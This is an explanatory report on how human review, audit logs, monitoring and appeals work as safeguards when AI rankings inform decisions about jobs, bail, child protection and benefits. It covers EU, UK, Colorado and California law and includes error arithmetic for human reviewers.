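# Human review, audit logs and appeals as safeguards when AI rankings inform decisions about people

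## How AI rankings enter decisions, and the four safeguards

Employers, courts, welfare offices and child protection agencies use ranking systems, software that gives each person a score and orders people by it. Staff then decide whom to interview, release, investigate or help. The provider is the organisation that builds or sells the system, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it to make decisions. Someone ranked low can miss out on a job, and someone ranked high on a list of suspected frauds can have a payment delayed. Regulators and researchers have therefore proposed safeguards, four of which recur: human review, audit logs, monitoring with correction, and appeals.

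### From application to rejection email

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives an illustration in *Key findings*, a chapter of its 2026 report *Recruitment rewired*. A company receives around 10,000 applications for 100 roles in its yearly recruitment drive for apprentices and graduates. Everyone who meets the basic requirements, such as the right to work in the UK, takes an assessment of personality traits that the company considers desirable. The illustration ends there, but other examples in the report cover the remaining steps.

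ICO's *Understanding how meaningful human involvement applies* describes a hiring manager who sets in advance which personality types, behaviours or skills a tool should look for. The tool uses applicants' answers to work out an overall "fit" score for each of them. Anyone below a minimum pass mark gets a pre-written rejection email. The tool sorts the rest from highest to lowest, managers offer interviews to those at the top, and a manager rejects the others without considering every application. The pass mark is a cut-off, meaning a score or position below which a person goes no further. The last interview slot is also a cut-off, even if nobody wrote it down as a number.

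The manager usually sees a dashboard. In one case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, it marks each candidate red, amber or green and includes a copy of their answers. The manager had been trained to review every score, but concentrated on the greens, looked at some of the ambers and only glanced at the reds before rejecting them. A system provides decision support when a person uses its output but really makes the decision. When no person is meaningfully involved, data protection law treats the decision as solely automated. The ICO classed the red rejections as solely automated even though a manager had clicked the button, and it suspects that many employers are in the same position.

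ICO's *Transparency and safeguards* describes an automatic rejection email that does not tell the applicant how to ask for human review, add information or challenge the decision.

In *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, a review of AI recruitment systems, Zhao and Wei (2026) point out that errors at an early stage limit what later stages can recover. Even good interviewers cannot choose an able applicant whom the assessment ranked 3,000th. That applicant is a missed case, meaning a person who lost a chance or a service because the system ranked them too low. Missed cases are also hard to notice because the company never sees rejected applicants do the job.

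### How a ranking differs from a yes or no

A yes-or-no system (a classifier) labels each person separately. A ranking places people relative to each other, so one person's result depends on everyone else's. *Fairness in Ranking* (Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich, 2021) treats this as the crucial difference. Suppose the company in the ICO's illustration has time for 400 interviews. A yes-or-no test might find 6,000 of the 10,000 applicants suitable, but the ranking still has to leave out 5,600 of them, and the applicant ranked 401st loses the last interview to the one ranked 400th. If a fault adds a few points to some people's scores, others drop below the cutoff even though the system scored them correctly.

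The order also depends on what the score measures. Zehlike and colleagues use an invented example of eight university applicants, of whom the top four get interviews. Adding up school grades and two test results puts applicant *b* first and applicant *k* sixth. A score that predicts success in humanities subjects puts *k* first and *b* joint last. A reviewer who checked the sums would find no error in either calculation.

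Position matters even among those who stay on the list. *Fair ranking* (2022) notes that readers often start at the top and stop when they find someone satisfactory, so people lower down get less attention. Measures of a ranking's quality commonly account for this by dividing the score of the person in position *i* by log₂(*i* + 1). This gives first place a weight of 1, third place 0.5, tenth place about 0.29 and hundredth place about 0.15. These weights are a convention, and only observation can show how quickly a particular hiring manager loses interest.

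A ranking must also put equally qualified people in order. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, built pairs of CVs in which one candidate had strictly more of the relevant qualifications, and other pairs in which the candidates were equal. Larger and newer language models did better on the unequal pairs; Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, chose the stronger candidate 96% of the time. On the equal pairs, the models did not reliably decline to choose. An employer who demands a list of the top 400 removes the option to decline, so something other than merit decides which of several equal candidates comes 400th.

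Scores keep information that a yes-or-no answer loses. When Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's CV, one language model's average score for the CV fell from 72.0 to 59.5. When the same model was asked only whether to shortlist the candidate, its answer was yes for both versions every time.

### Points, trained models and language models

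Rankings come from different kinds of software. The oldest kind still in wide use is the statistical score, which adds up points for a handful of risk factors. One example is the Public Safety Assessment, which American courts use in bail decisions. Its developers built it from about 750,000 cases. It rates a defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court and again on the risk of new criminal activity, and adds a flag for violence. *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025) reports that 12 of New Mexico's 13 judicial districts now use it as decision support. The scale orders people by risk, although judges don't pick defendants from a list and release isn't rationed as jobs are. The ranking was informative in the two districts with good enough data, where 90% of released defendants in the lowest risk category came to court, but so did 48.5% of those in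 the highest.

Trained models learn their weights from past records. In hiring, matching models learn from earlier applications, clicks and hires which CVs go with which jobs. In child protection, Allegheny County's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* has since 2016 estimated the likelihood that a child will come to harm within two years, for staff who decide whether to investigate a report of abuse or neglect. In benefit checks, the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) describes in DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* a machine-learning model that assesses requests for an advance on a first benefit payment. The scale is large: DWP paid 1.4 million advances in 2024 to 2025. The requests that the model rates as the highest fraud risk go to an employee for review, according to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*

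Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, are the newest ranking tools. An employer can give one a job description and a pile of CVs and ask for scores or an order without training anything. Roy and colleagues tested four such models on 210 CVs for 14 jobs in India. The cutoff score that best matched each model's own shortlist-or-reject answers was 53 for one model, 56 for another and 73 for the other two. A score of 65 would therefore mean an interview under two of the models and a rejection under the other two. The order of the CVs also changed the result. The strongest of four CVs was most likely to win when it came last. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found that five models instead favoured candidates listed first, and that this effect was as large as any demographic effect they measured. An employer cannot assume either direction and has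 to test the system it uses.

### The four safeguards

In **human review**, a person who can change the result examines a system's output before or after the result takes effect. Review should catch wrong scores in individual cases, such as an applicant whose answers are much better than their score or a claimant with an innocent explanation. An override is a reviewer's decision to depart from the system's recommendation. In Allegheny County, the software sets a default decision for some reports. If the score is 18 to 20 and there is a child under 16 in the household, the screener sees the label "high-risk protocol" instead of a number, and the default is to investigate. If the score is 1 to 12 and there is no child under seven, the default is to screen the report out. Supervisors can override both defaults and regularly do, according to the county's human services department (Allegheny County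 DHS, 2024).

The main threat to human review is automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output even when other available evidence contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two forms of this bias with automated systems generally. People overlook problems that the system does not flag, and they act on its advice when the advice is wrong. On a ranked list, the manager who never opens the red files makes the first mistake, and the official who stops a payment because the claimant's score is high may be making the second. The strength of the bias varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions, so it depends partly on design.

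Even a perfectly independent reviewer can miss errors, because the ranking tends to determine which cases get reviewed. Officials who check only the riskiest benefit claims can clear an innocent claimant, but they never see fraud in the claims that the model scored as safe. Hiring managers who read only the top 400 applications can turn down a weak candidate, but they won't find a strong one ranked 3,000th. To find missed cases, someone also has to read files from the bottom of the list.

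Reviewers also need suitable working conditions. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, lists four in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025): a way to intervene, the information needed to judge the output, real authority to override it, and intentions that fit the role. Monitoring can provide some of this information by showing reviewers where the system tends to go wrong.

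**An audit log** is a time-stamped record of inputs, system version, outputs and human actions that lets someone reconstruct a decision later. It doesn't change any decision by itself, but it can help identify errors of process, such as a pass mark that moved halfway through a recruitment drive or a manager who rejected 3,000 people in a minute. The software has to write the log as events happen, because nobody can recreate it properly afterwards. Roy and colleagues add that the log should record assessments separately from authorised exceptions. If an administrator waives the degree requirement for one applicant, the decision changes but the applicant still has no degree, and a later reader needs to see both facts. A log depends on reviewers to enter their reasons and on an investigator or appeal body to read it.

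**Monitoring** looks for errors that show only across many cases. If a tool scores every woman five points too low, no single file looks odd, but a bias audit, which tests whether results differ between groups such as sexes or ethnic groups, can reveal the pattern. Monitoring should also catch drift, which occurs when changes over time in the data, the people ranked or the model make earlier tests unreliable. In New Mexico's largest county, a 2024 re-examination of the bail score found that its overall accuracy was stable, but that some of its age-related factors had almost no connection with the outcomes they were meant to predict. Detection helps only if someone then changes the system. CJA, the agency behind New York City's pretrial score, announced in *Updating the Data* (March 2026) that it had updated the court reappearance figures the score uses.

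Monitoring happens at intervals and after the fact, and it depends on the quality of the records. Severson and colleagues began with 53,268 potential cases but could use only 10,872, mostly because the jail data were poor. Race and ethnicity were missing for 64.6% of their sample, so they could not test whether the score worked equally well across racial groups.

**An appeal** is a request by the person affected that someone re-examine a decision and change it if it is wrong. It can introduce facts the system never had and correct individual errors that disappear in an average. Roy and colleagues put different Indian surnames on the same CVs and found no significant difference overall between surnames from the constitutionally protected castes and tribes and other surnames. A bias audit might well have stopped at that finding. Yet one model gave the same IT candidate 55 under one surname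 and 78 under another, and only a challenge to that score would help the person who got 55.

Appeals come last and depend most on the other safeguards. The applicant needs a notice that says what happened and how to object, the appeal body needs a log to check the complaint against, and someone with the power to override the decision has to hear the appeal. One employer in the ICO's inquiry told candidates they had a right to human intervention but had no procedure for handling the requests. Limited places are a further problem because once the company has filled its 100 posts, an applicant who wins an appeal may get an apology or a place in next year's round, but probably not the job.

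### What counts as working

The EDPS calls oversight effective when it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, but this definition leaves open which outcomes. A safeguard might reduce errors overall, reduce discrimination between groups, give redress to the individual or make someone answerable for the decision, and achieving one of these does not guarantee the others. Fifty successful appeals in the recruitment drive would give fifty people redress but change only half a percent of the results. A complete log could show who rejected a good applicant without reversing the rejection.

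The types of evidence are similarly varied. Legal texts set out what organisations must do, and arithmetic shows the most checking a given number of reviewers could do. Experimenters can plant wrong scores and count how many participants correct, while field studies follow caseworkers and judges under real pressure, usually without a known right answer for each case. Logs and technical tests provide evidence about the system itself. Appeal statistics cover only people who complained, so a high overturn rate (the share of decided appeals that change the original decision) may reflect a bad system or a careful choice of which cases to bring. Regulators' inquiries, surveys and interviews depend largely on what organisations and staff are willing to disclose. Case reports on benefits, teaching and school grades describe failures in detail, but they come from systems that went wrong badly enough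 for someone to investigate.

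## What laws require of organisations that use rankings

In December 2026, employers that rank job applicants do not yet have to follow several of the most detailed rules that have been published. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts solely automated decisions, and the AI Act, a 2024 law on artificial intelligence, adds duties for systems that it classes as high-risk. An EU directive also covers people who find work through digital platforms, such as couriers and taxi drivers. The UK rewrote its version of the GDPR rule in 2025. Rules in Colorado and California begin on 1 January 2027.

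| Law | Whom it binds | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Organisations that use personal data under EU law | Has applied since May 2018 |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Organisations that use personal data under UK law | In force since February 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties for hiring and other listed uses | Providers and deployers | Most start on 2 December 2027 |
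| EU Platform Work Directive | Digital labour platforms | Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Providers and deployers doing business in the state | Covers decisions from 1 January 2027 |
| California, privacy rules on automated decisions | Businesses covered by the state's privacy act | Duties start on 1 January 2027 |

### When the AI Act's duties begin

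The AI Act puts heavy duties on systems for the uses listed in its Annex III, which include hiring, education, access to public benefits, law enforcement and the courts. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026) postponed the start of those duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, on the ground that technical standards and national supervisors were not ready. Sources disagree on when the EU adopted the regulation, probably because adoption took several steps. Parliament settled its position on 16 June, and the Council of the European Union (2026) took its decision on 29 June. The regulation is dated 8 July, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect on 27 July. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, objects in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the EU postponed the duties without fixing the rules.

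The postponement covers three sections of the Act, which contain the articles on human oversight (14), logs (12 and 19) and deployers' duties (26). Article 72, on monitoring after sale, and Article 86, on explanations, are in other chapters and still apply from 2 August 2026. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) confirms that the amendment changed the dates of only those obligations it specifically addressed.

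For now, though, Articles 72 and 86 may apply to few systems, if any. Both concern high-risk systems, and Article 6, which defines them, is in one of the postponed sections. If an applicant asked for an Article 86 explanation today, an employer might argue that no hiring tool is legally high-risk until December 2027. That argument is plausible, and a court may have to settle it.

Many systems will stay outside the high-risk rules even after that date. A system that reached the market earlier comes under them only if its design later changes significantly. According to the amendment's preamble, a provider that has lawfully sold one copy can keep selling the same model without meeting those rules. An employer could therefore buy a ranking tool in 2029 and have none of the high-risk duties. The exemption also gives providers a reason not to update an ageing model, even if the applicants or the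 jobs have changed. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030.

### Which decisions the laws reach

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still take such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 22 does not apply when a person uses a score but really makes the decision themselves.

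The EU Court of Justice narrowed that loophole in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit information agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. The judges were concerned that applicants would otherwise get no explanation from either company, because the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated and SCHUFA would not owe an explanation if it had made no decision.

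The same reasoning should apply to a hiring platform whose scores an employer follows almost automatically. However, the court did not say how much reliance counts as "strong", and a rejected applicant rarely knows how often the employer departs from the ranking.

The UK has kept the word "solely" but loosened the restriction. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK's version of the GDPR with four new articles:

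- Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", and organisations must consider how far profiling produced the decision.
- Article 22B keeps tight restrictions on decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.
- Article 22C allows other significant decisions on most of the usual legal grounds for using personal data, if the organisation provides safeguards. It must inform people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.
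- Article 22D lets ministers specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement.

A British employer can now automate rejections that the old rule would probably have prohibited, so applicants depend more on the safeguards in Article 22C.

A token human review does not remove anyone's rights under either the EU or the UK rule. The ICO's view of the barely read red rejections is an example. But the employer is the first to judge whether its own review is meaningful. If it decides that the review is meaningful, it sends no notice about automated decisions and offers no human intervention, so the applicant has no reason to suspect that anything is missing. A regulator might disagree years later, but only if it investigates the employer's process.

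A conscientious reviewer has the same legal effect. Suppose software ranks an applicant 3,000th, and a manager spends five minutes carefully reviewing the file before rejecting it. The ranking may still have influenced the manager's view, but the applicant has no right under these articles to contest the result.

EU limits on automated decisions may loosen. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR that would let companies automate a decision needed for a contract even where a person could have made it. Parliament was still considering the proposal in August 2026, according to *AI Act* (Kowalski, 2026).

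California's privacy rules on automated decisions have a similar gap. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, review it along with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. These conditions are sensible, but a business that meets them is exempt from the rules.

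The AI Act avoids the problem by classifying systems according to their purpose. The European Commission's *Employment*, a page of worked examples, describes a tool that scores candidates and gives recruiters a "top 5" list. Recruiters can override the list, but the tool is still high-risk because its rankings are a primary input to the decision. Kowalski explains that the Commission's draft guidelines treat human oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems, so providing it cannot stop a system from being high-risk.

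The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers technology whose output helps someone make a decision about a person, and it explicitly lists rankings and scores as outputs. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the result, "including by constraining, ranking, scoring" or recommending. The act covers decisions about jobs, education, housing, lending, insurance, health care and public benefits. It does not list bail, and it excludes some fraud-prevention activities, so it might not cover a fraud score like the DWP's.

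The two American laws can therefore treat the same hiring process differently. If a recruiter understands the scores, reads every CV and is free to choose anyone, California's rules on automated decisions would not apply to the employer, but Colorado's would if the ranking made a difference to who got the job.

The EU's Platform Work Directive also applies to decisions that are not solely automated. It covers systems that take or support decisions about platform workers, including decisions on recruitment, pay and access to jobs.

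### Human review

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, detect anomalies, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Providers must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, particularly where a system gives information or recommendations for people to act on, as most ranking systems do. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first provision of EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly (*Automation Bias in the AI Act*, 2025).

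Awareness is a modest aim, because a provider might meet it with a warning on the dashboard and a page in the manual. A manager could read both and still skip the files marked red.

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers have their own duty to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It leaves them free to organise their own resources and sets no minimum time per file or number of reviewers. Laux and Ruschemeier see a mismatch between the provider's duty to enable awareness of automation bias and the causes of that bias, which include the reviewer's motivation and the organisation around them. An employer that gives one recruiter 3,000 files to review makes the bias more likely, even if the provider has warned about it.

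A weaker training duty already applies. Article 4 of the European Union's AI Act, as amended in July 2026, requires providers and deployers to support the development of their staff's "AI literacy", but does not require them to guarantee any specific level of it.

Colorado comes closer to regulating how the reviewer behaves. Its definition of meaningful human review requires a trained person with authority to approve, change or override the decision. That person must consider the available relevant primary evidence, such as the CV, and must not "default to the system output". They also need enough information to understand the system's intended use, its limitations, the kinds of data it used and the main factors behind the output. But the act requires this review only when someone asks for it after an adverse decision, so it does not oblige an employer to have a person look at the file before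 sending a rejection.

The Platform Work Directive has the firmest rule, under which only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. Platforms must give the people who oversee their automated systems the authority to override those systems, and may not dismiss or discipline them for using it. The other laws have few provisions on how an employer may treat a reviewer who it thinks disagrees with the software too often.

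### Logs and records

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers (under Article 19) and deployers (under Article 26) must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise. Article 12 gives purposes for the logs, such as identifying risks and supporting monitoring, but leaves most of their content open. It sets a minimum list of entries only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a public place.

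Six months is short for someone who wants to challenge a decision. An applicant who is rejected in January and first hears of a fault in the tool in September may find that the employer has lawfully deleted the log. Keeping logs for longer also creates a privacy risk, because they contain personal data about thousands of people whom the employer never hired. Under Article 26, data protection law therefore takes precedence where the two conflict.

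Colorado's period is longer, at three years from the decision. But deployers need only keep records "reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance" with the act. The act's examples are version identifiers, change logs and documents about changes made to reduce risks. A deployer might comply without keeping an applicant's score or the reviewer's reasons. Providers must also keep records for three years, including the notices of significant updates they send to deployers. Those notices could help an investigator establish which version of the software scored a particular person.

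### Monitoring and correction

The AI Act divides monitoring between provider and deployer. Under Article 72, the provider must collect and analyse data on how a high-risk system performs throughout its lifetime, following a written plan. The 2026 amendment dropped the single binding template for these plans and instead requires the Commission to publish guidance, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. Under Article 26, deployers must monitor the system in operation, following the provider's instructions. If they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend its use.

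Checking for bias is also legally difficult, because a company must know people's ethnicity to compare results between ethnic groups, and the GDPR restricts the use of such data. The European Union's amendment added Article 4a, which permits this use in exceptional cases. The company must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must also limit who has access, keep the data from other parties and delete it when the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. Deployers may use this permission too, so an employer could test its own results and not just rely on the provider's, although Article 4a does not require it to.

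Colorado replaced its 2024 AI act with a narrower one before the original took effect. The 2024 act would have required organisations that use AI systems to take steps to prevent discrimination. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026, two months before the start date. The governor signed the replacement on 14 May. *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) describes the new act as concentrating on transparency, documentation and individual rights. Providers must give organisations that use their systems instructions for monitoring, but the act has no general duty to test for bias, unlike New York City's law on hiring tools, which requires a yearly bias audit.

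This leaves a gap in Colorado's protection, because a woman can learn from a notice that software scored her, but not that it marks women down. Existing discrimination law still covers her case, and the act requires courts to divide fault between provider and deployer according to their share in the violation. It also voids contracts in which one agrees to cover liability for the other's discrimination. These rules give both companies a financial reason to look for bias, but only if they expect somebody to sue.

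### Explanations and appeals

In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled on how much an organisation must explain about a solely automated decision. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step in the calculation would meet this requirement. Telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough. If the company claims that part of the answer is a trade secret, it must give that information to the regulator or court, which then decides what the customer may see.

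Explaining what would have changed a decision is harder when the decision depends on a ranking. "With two more years' experience your score would have been 71" is informative if the pass mark is 70. It is less useful if the employer interviews the 400 highest scorers, because the score needed depends on who else applied. A proper explanation would have to include the score of the lowest scorer invited.

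Article 86 of the AI Act is meant to cover decisions in which a human took part. It entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 86*). The decision must be based on the output of a listed high-risk system, have legal or similarly significant effects, and, in the person's view, harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where EU law does not already provide it. It is unlikely to change much, according to a commentary published by the research programme AlgoSoc, because it is secondary to the GDPR's version and covers only high-risk systems. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), written for Europe's consumer organisations, argues that the explanations must be good enough for people to challenge decisions effectively.

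A larger limitation of Article 86 is that it gives people a right to an explanation but not to have the decision changed. An applicant rejected by a manager who had properly reviewed the file could learn how the ranking worked but still have nobody to appeal to. She would have to rely on other laws, such as the ban on discrimination.

Colorado sets out the most complete sequence for an individual. The steps in the Colorado General Assembly's act are:

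1. Before the decision, the deployer gives notice that it uses the technology. A prominent public notice or link is enough.
2. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, the deployer describes in plain language the decision and the part the system played. It also explains the person's rights and how to ask for further details, such as the system's name, its version and the sources of the data.
3. The person can ask how to correct inaccurate personal data.
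4. The person can ask for meaningful human review and reconsideration, "to the extent commercially reasonable".

The last two steps have large exceptions. The right to correction does not cover opinions, predictions or scores. If a system recorded the wrong degree, the applicant can have it corrected. If his score depended on his surname, as one did in Roy and colleagues' tests, there is no false fact to correct, and only human review could help. An employer with 9,900 rejected applicants could argue that reviewing their cases on request is not commercially reasonable. The state's attorney general has until 1 January 2027 to adopt rules, which may settle when that argument holds.

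Enforcement is also limited. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and deployers usually get 60 days to fix a violation before any court action. The act creates no new right for individuals to sue. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work needs 0.4 of a full-time employee. Davis Wright Tremaine noted in May 2026 that a pending lawsuit by the AI company x.AI could still delay the act's start.

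California lets people opt out of automated decisions, but a business can refuse if it offers an appeal to a qualified human reviewer who can overturn the decision. In hiring, it can also refuse if it uses the tool only to assess ability to do the job, and the tool works as intended and does not unlawfully discriminate. Platform workers in the EU have a stronger right to a review. The platform must answer a request for review within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, pay compensation.

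### Does a duty to oversee protect anyone?

Most of these laws assume that a competent person with enough authority will catch a system's mistakes. Green (2022) challenged that assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, after collecting 41 policy documents from around the world. They included passed and proposed laws, official guidance, and manuals and court cases on American criminal justice scores and the Allegheny tool. Twenty of them, all passed or proposed legislation, restrict "solely" automated decisions. The rest stress that a human keeps discretion over the decision or require meaningful human involvement.

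Green's first objection is that most research suggests people cannot reliably do what these policies ask of them. The second, which follows from the first, is that if a human's presence makes an algorithm acceptable, an agency can adopt a faulty one and stop worrying about it. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the caseworker who approved the result. Green calls this "a false sense of security". The argument predates the final AI Act, which names automation bias and requires that overseers have training and authority. However, Articles 14 and 26 do not require a deployer to show that its overseers catch errors.

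Green proposes moving the main check from individual cases to the institution. An agency would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision. Adding a human reviewer would not justify using a tool that violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy. If the agency proposes human oversight, it would need evidence that this oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. It would then publish the justification, and could not use the system until the public had reviewed and approved it.

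The AI Act has a partial equivalent in Article 27. Before using certain high-risk systems, public bodies and some private deployers must assess the effects on fundamental rights, describe their oversight measures and notify the authorities. This duty starts in December 2027 with the others. Deployers do not have to show that the oversight works or get the public's approval.

There is also a good case for keeping a responsible human, much of which Green presents. Caseworkers, judges and teachers apply general rules to people whose circumstances nobody foresaw. A fixed scoring rule cannot reflect a fact it has no field for, such as an applicant having spent a two-year gap in their CV caring for a dying parent. Green also cites the view that decisions involving ethics or context need human judgement to be just in the individual case. A named official can be required to give reasons and answer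 for them, which matters to the person affected even when the decision stands.

Institutional approval cannot replace these safeguards, because it happens before the system has scored anyone and concerns the system as a whole. Green agrees, and wants neither to abandon human oversight nor to ban algorithms from government. Green mainly disagrees with current laws about when an organisation must show that its reviewers are effective. The laws let it assume they are until someone shows otherwise, whereas Green would require it to produce evidence first.

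That order matters because showing otherwise is so hard. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that proving automation bias often requires knowing the correct, unbiased decision, and for many decisions nobody does. Suppose a recruiter agrees with the ranking 98% of the time. The recruiter may be deferring to the software, or the software may be good. A single rejected applicant can seldom tell which, and a regulator may struggle to tell even with all the files. The same difficulty arises under Colorado's rule against defaulting to the output, since a reviewer who defaults to the output and one who agrees with it reach the same result.

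The problem is easier before a system goes into use, when an agency can still test its staff on files with planted errors. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards for the AI Act refer to current research on automation bias, which is a more modest proposal than Green's. Those standards are still late, and the delay was one of the EU's reasons for the postponement.

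## The theory and arithmetic of reviewing a ranked list

Green would require an organisation to show that its reviewers are effective, so it must first decide what an effective reviewer does. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight and argue that a reviewer achieves it only if four conditions are met.

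### Four conditions for effective oversight

The EDPS's list also includes three of these, in slightly different words: causal power to change the result, epistemic access (enough knowledge to recognise a risk and know what would reduce it) and fitting intentions. For a tool that assesses university applications, causal power might only mean being able to disregard its recommendation and report problems to the provider. Fitting intentions matter because a racist who oversees admissions might have that power and all the necessary knowledge, and use them to mark down people of colour. The remaining condition is self-control, the ability to choose an action and carry it out, which reviewers can lose through lack of sleep or because the job is too dull to hold their attention.

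The EDPS adapted its list from this one but includes authority to override instead. The difference matters because someone who reads 500 CVs in a day may have no concentration left by the afternoon, even though they still have full authority to override.

Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible for the outcome. On that view, an employer cannot fairly blame a recruiter for missing an applicant whose file the recruiter had no chance to read. They also describe how good arrangements can backfire. An HR manager who must invite the best candidates and prevent unfairness may face a conflict if the only way to prevent unfairness is to invite people who look weaker on paper. Requiring reviewers to explain their decisions can make them more attentive, but if they must report every override, some will stop overriding.

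### Hits, false alarms and thresholds

The conditions leave open how much review achieves, and to estimate that someone has to count errors. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose doing so with signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint sounds. In a review, the "signal" is a wrong output, and there are four possible results:

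| | The output is wrong | The output is right |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer objects | Hit | False alarm |
| Reviewer accepts | Miss | Correct rejection |

Two properties of the reviewer determine how often each result occurs. Sensitivity is the ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones. The response threshold is the amount of evidence the reviewer wants before objecting. A reviewer who lowers the threshold gets more hits but also more false alarms. To get more hits without more false alarms, the reviewer has to become more sensitive, perhaps through better information or more time.

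Automation bias could affect a reviewer's sensitivity or their threshold for disagreeing with the software. A recruiter who skims the CV because a score is already on the screen loses sensitivity, while one who reads it properly but hesitates to contradict the software has a higher threshold. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that the usual measures, accuracy and agreement with the AI, do not reveal a shift in the threshold. Two groups of reviewers can be equally accurate while one lets through many more of the software's mistakes.

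### When review adds errors

Suppose a share *e* of a system's yes-or-no outputs is wrong. Reviewers fix a share *d* of the wrong ones (their hit rate) and spoil a share *f* of the right ones (their false alarm rate). The net gain per case is then:

*e·d* − (1 − *e*)*·f*

In 10,000 cases with *e* = 5%, *d* = 50% and *f* = 3%, the system gets 500 wrong, and reviewers fix 250 of them. Reviewers also make 285 of the 9,500 correct results wrong. Review therefore increases the number of errors from 500 to 535, which raises the error rate by 0.35 percentage points.

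The reviewers in this example are almost 17 times as likely to change a wrong result as a right one, but they introduce more errors than they correct because right results outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1. The same reviewers would reduce errors if the system were wrong in more than about 5.7% of cases. If it were wrong in 20% of cases, they would lower the error rate by 7.6 percentage points.

Reviewers could also do better at 5% by objecting less. The standard version of signal detection theory assumes that the evidence in right and wrong cases follows two bell curves of equal width. Under that assumption, reviewers with this sensitivity make the fewest errors if they fix about 27% of the wrong results and spoil about 0.6% of the right ones. Errors then fall from 500 to about 425, and overrides fall from 535 to about 190. A regulator who saw only the drop in overrides might suspect automation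 bias.

So far, the calculation has treated all errors as equally harmful, which they rarely are. Suppose the 10,000 cases are benefit claims that software recommends stopping as fraudulent, and 500 of the claimants are innocent. Reviewers clear 250 innocent people but also let through 285 fraudulent claims. If wrongly stopping a payment does five times as much harm as paying one fraudulent claim, the reviewers prevent harm equal to paying 1,250 fraudulent claims and add harm equal to paying 285, so the review is clearly worthwhile. Now suppose the software recommends paying all 10,000 claims, and 500 are fraudulent. The same reviewers stop 250 fraudulent claims but also stop payments to 285 innocent people. On the same scale, they prevent 250 units of harm and add 1,425.

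The best threshold for objecting to an output depends on how bad each kind of error is. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) sets this out for people who work with automated classifiers. If 5% of outputs are wrong and both kinds of error are equally bad, a reviewer should object only when the evidence is at least 19 times as likely if the output is wrong as if it is right. If leaving an error in place is five times as bad as creating one, the evidence need only be 3.8 times as likely. Reviewers can't work out the threshold unless the organisation tells them which error it considers worse.

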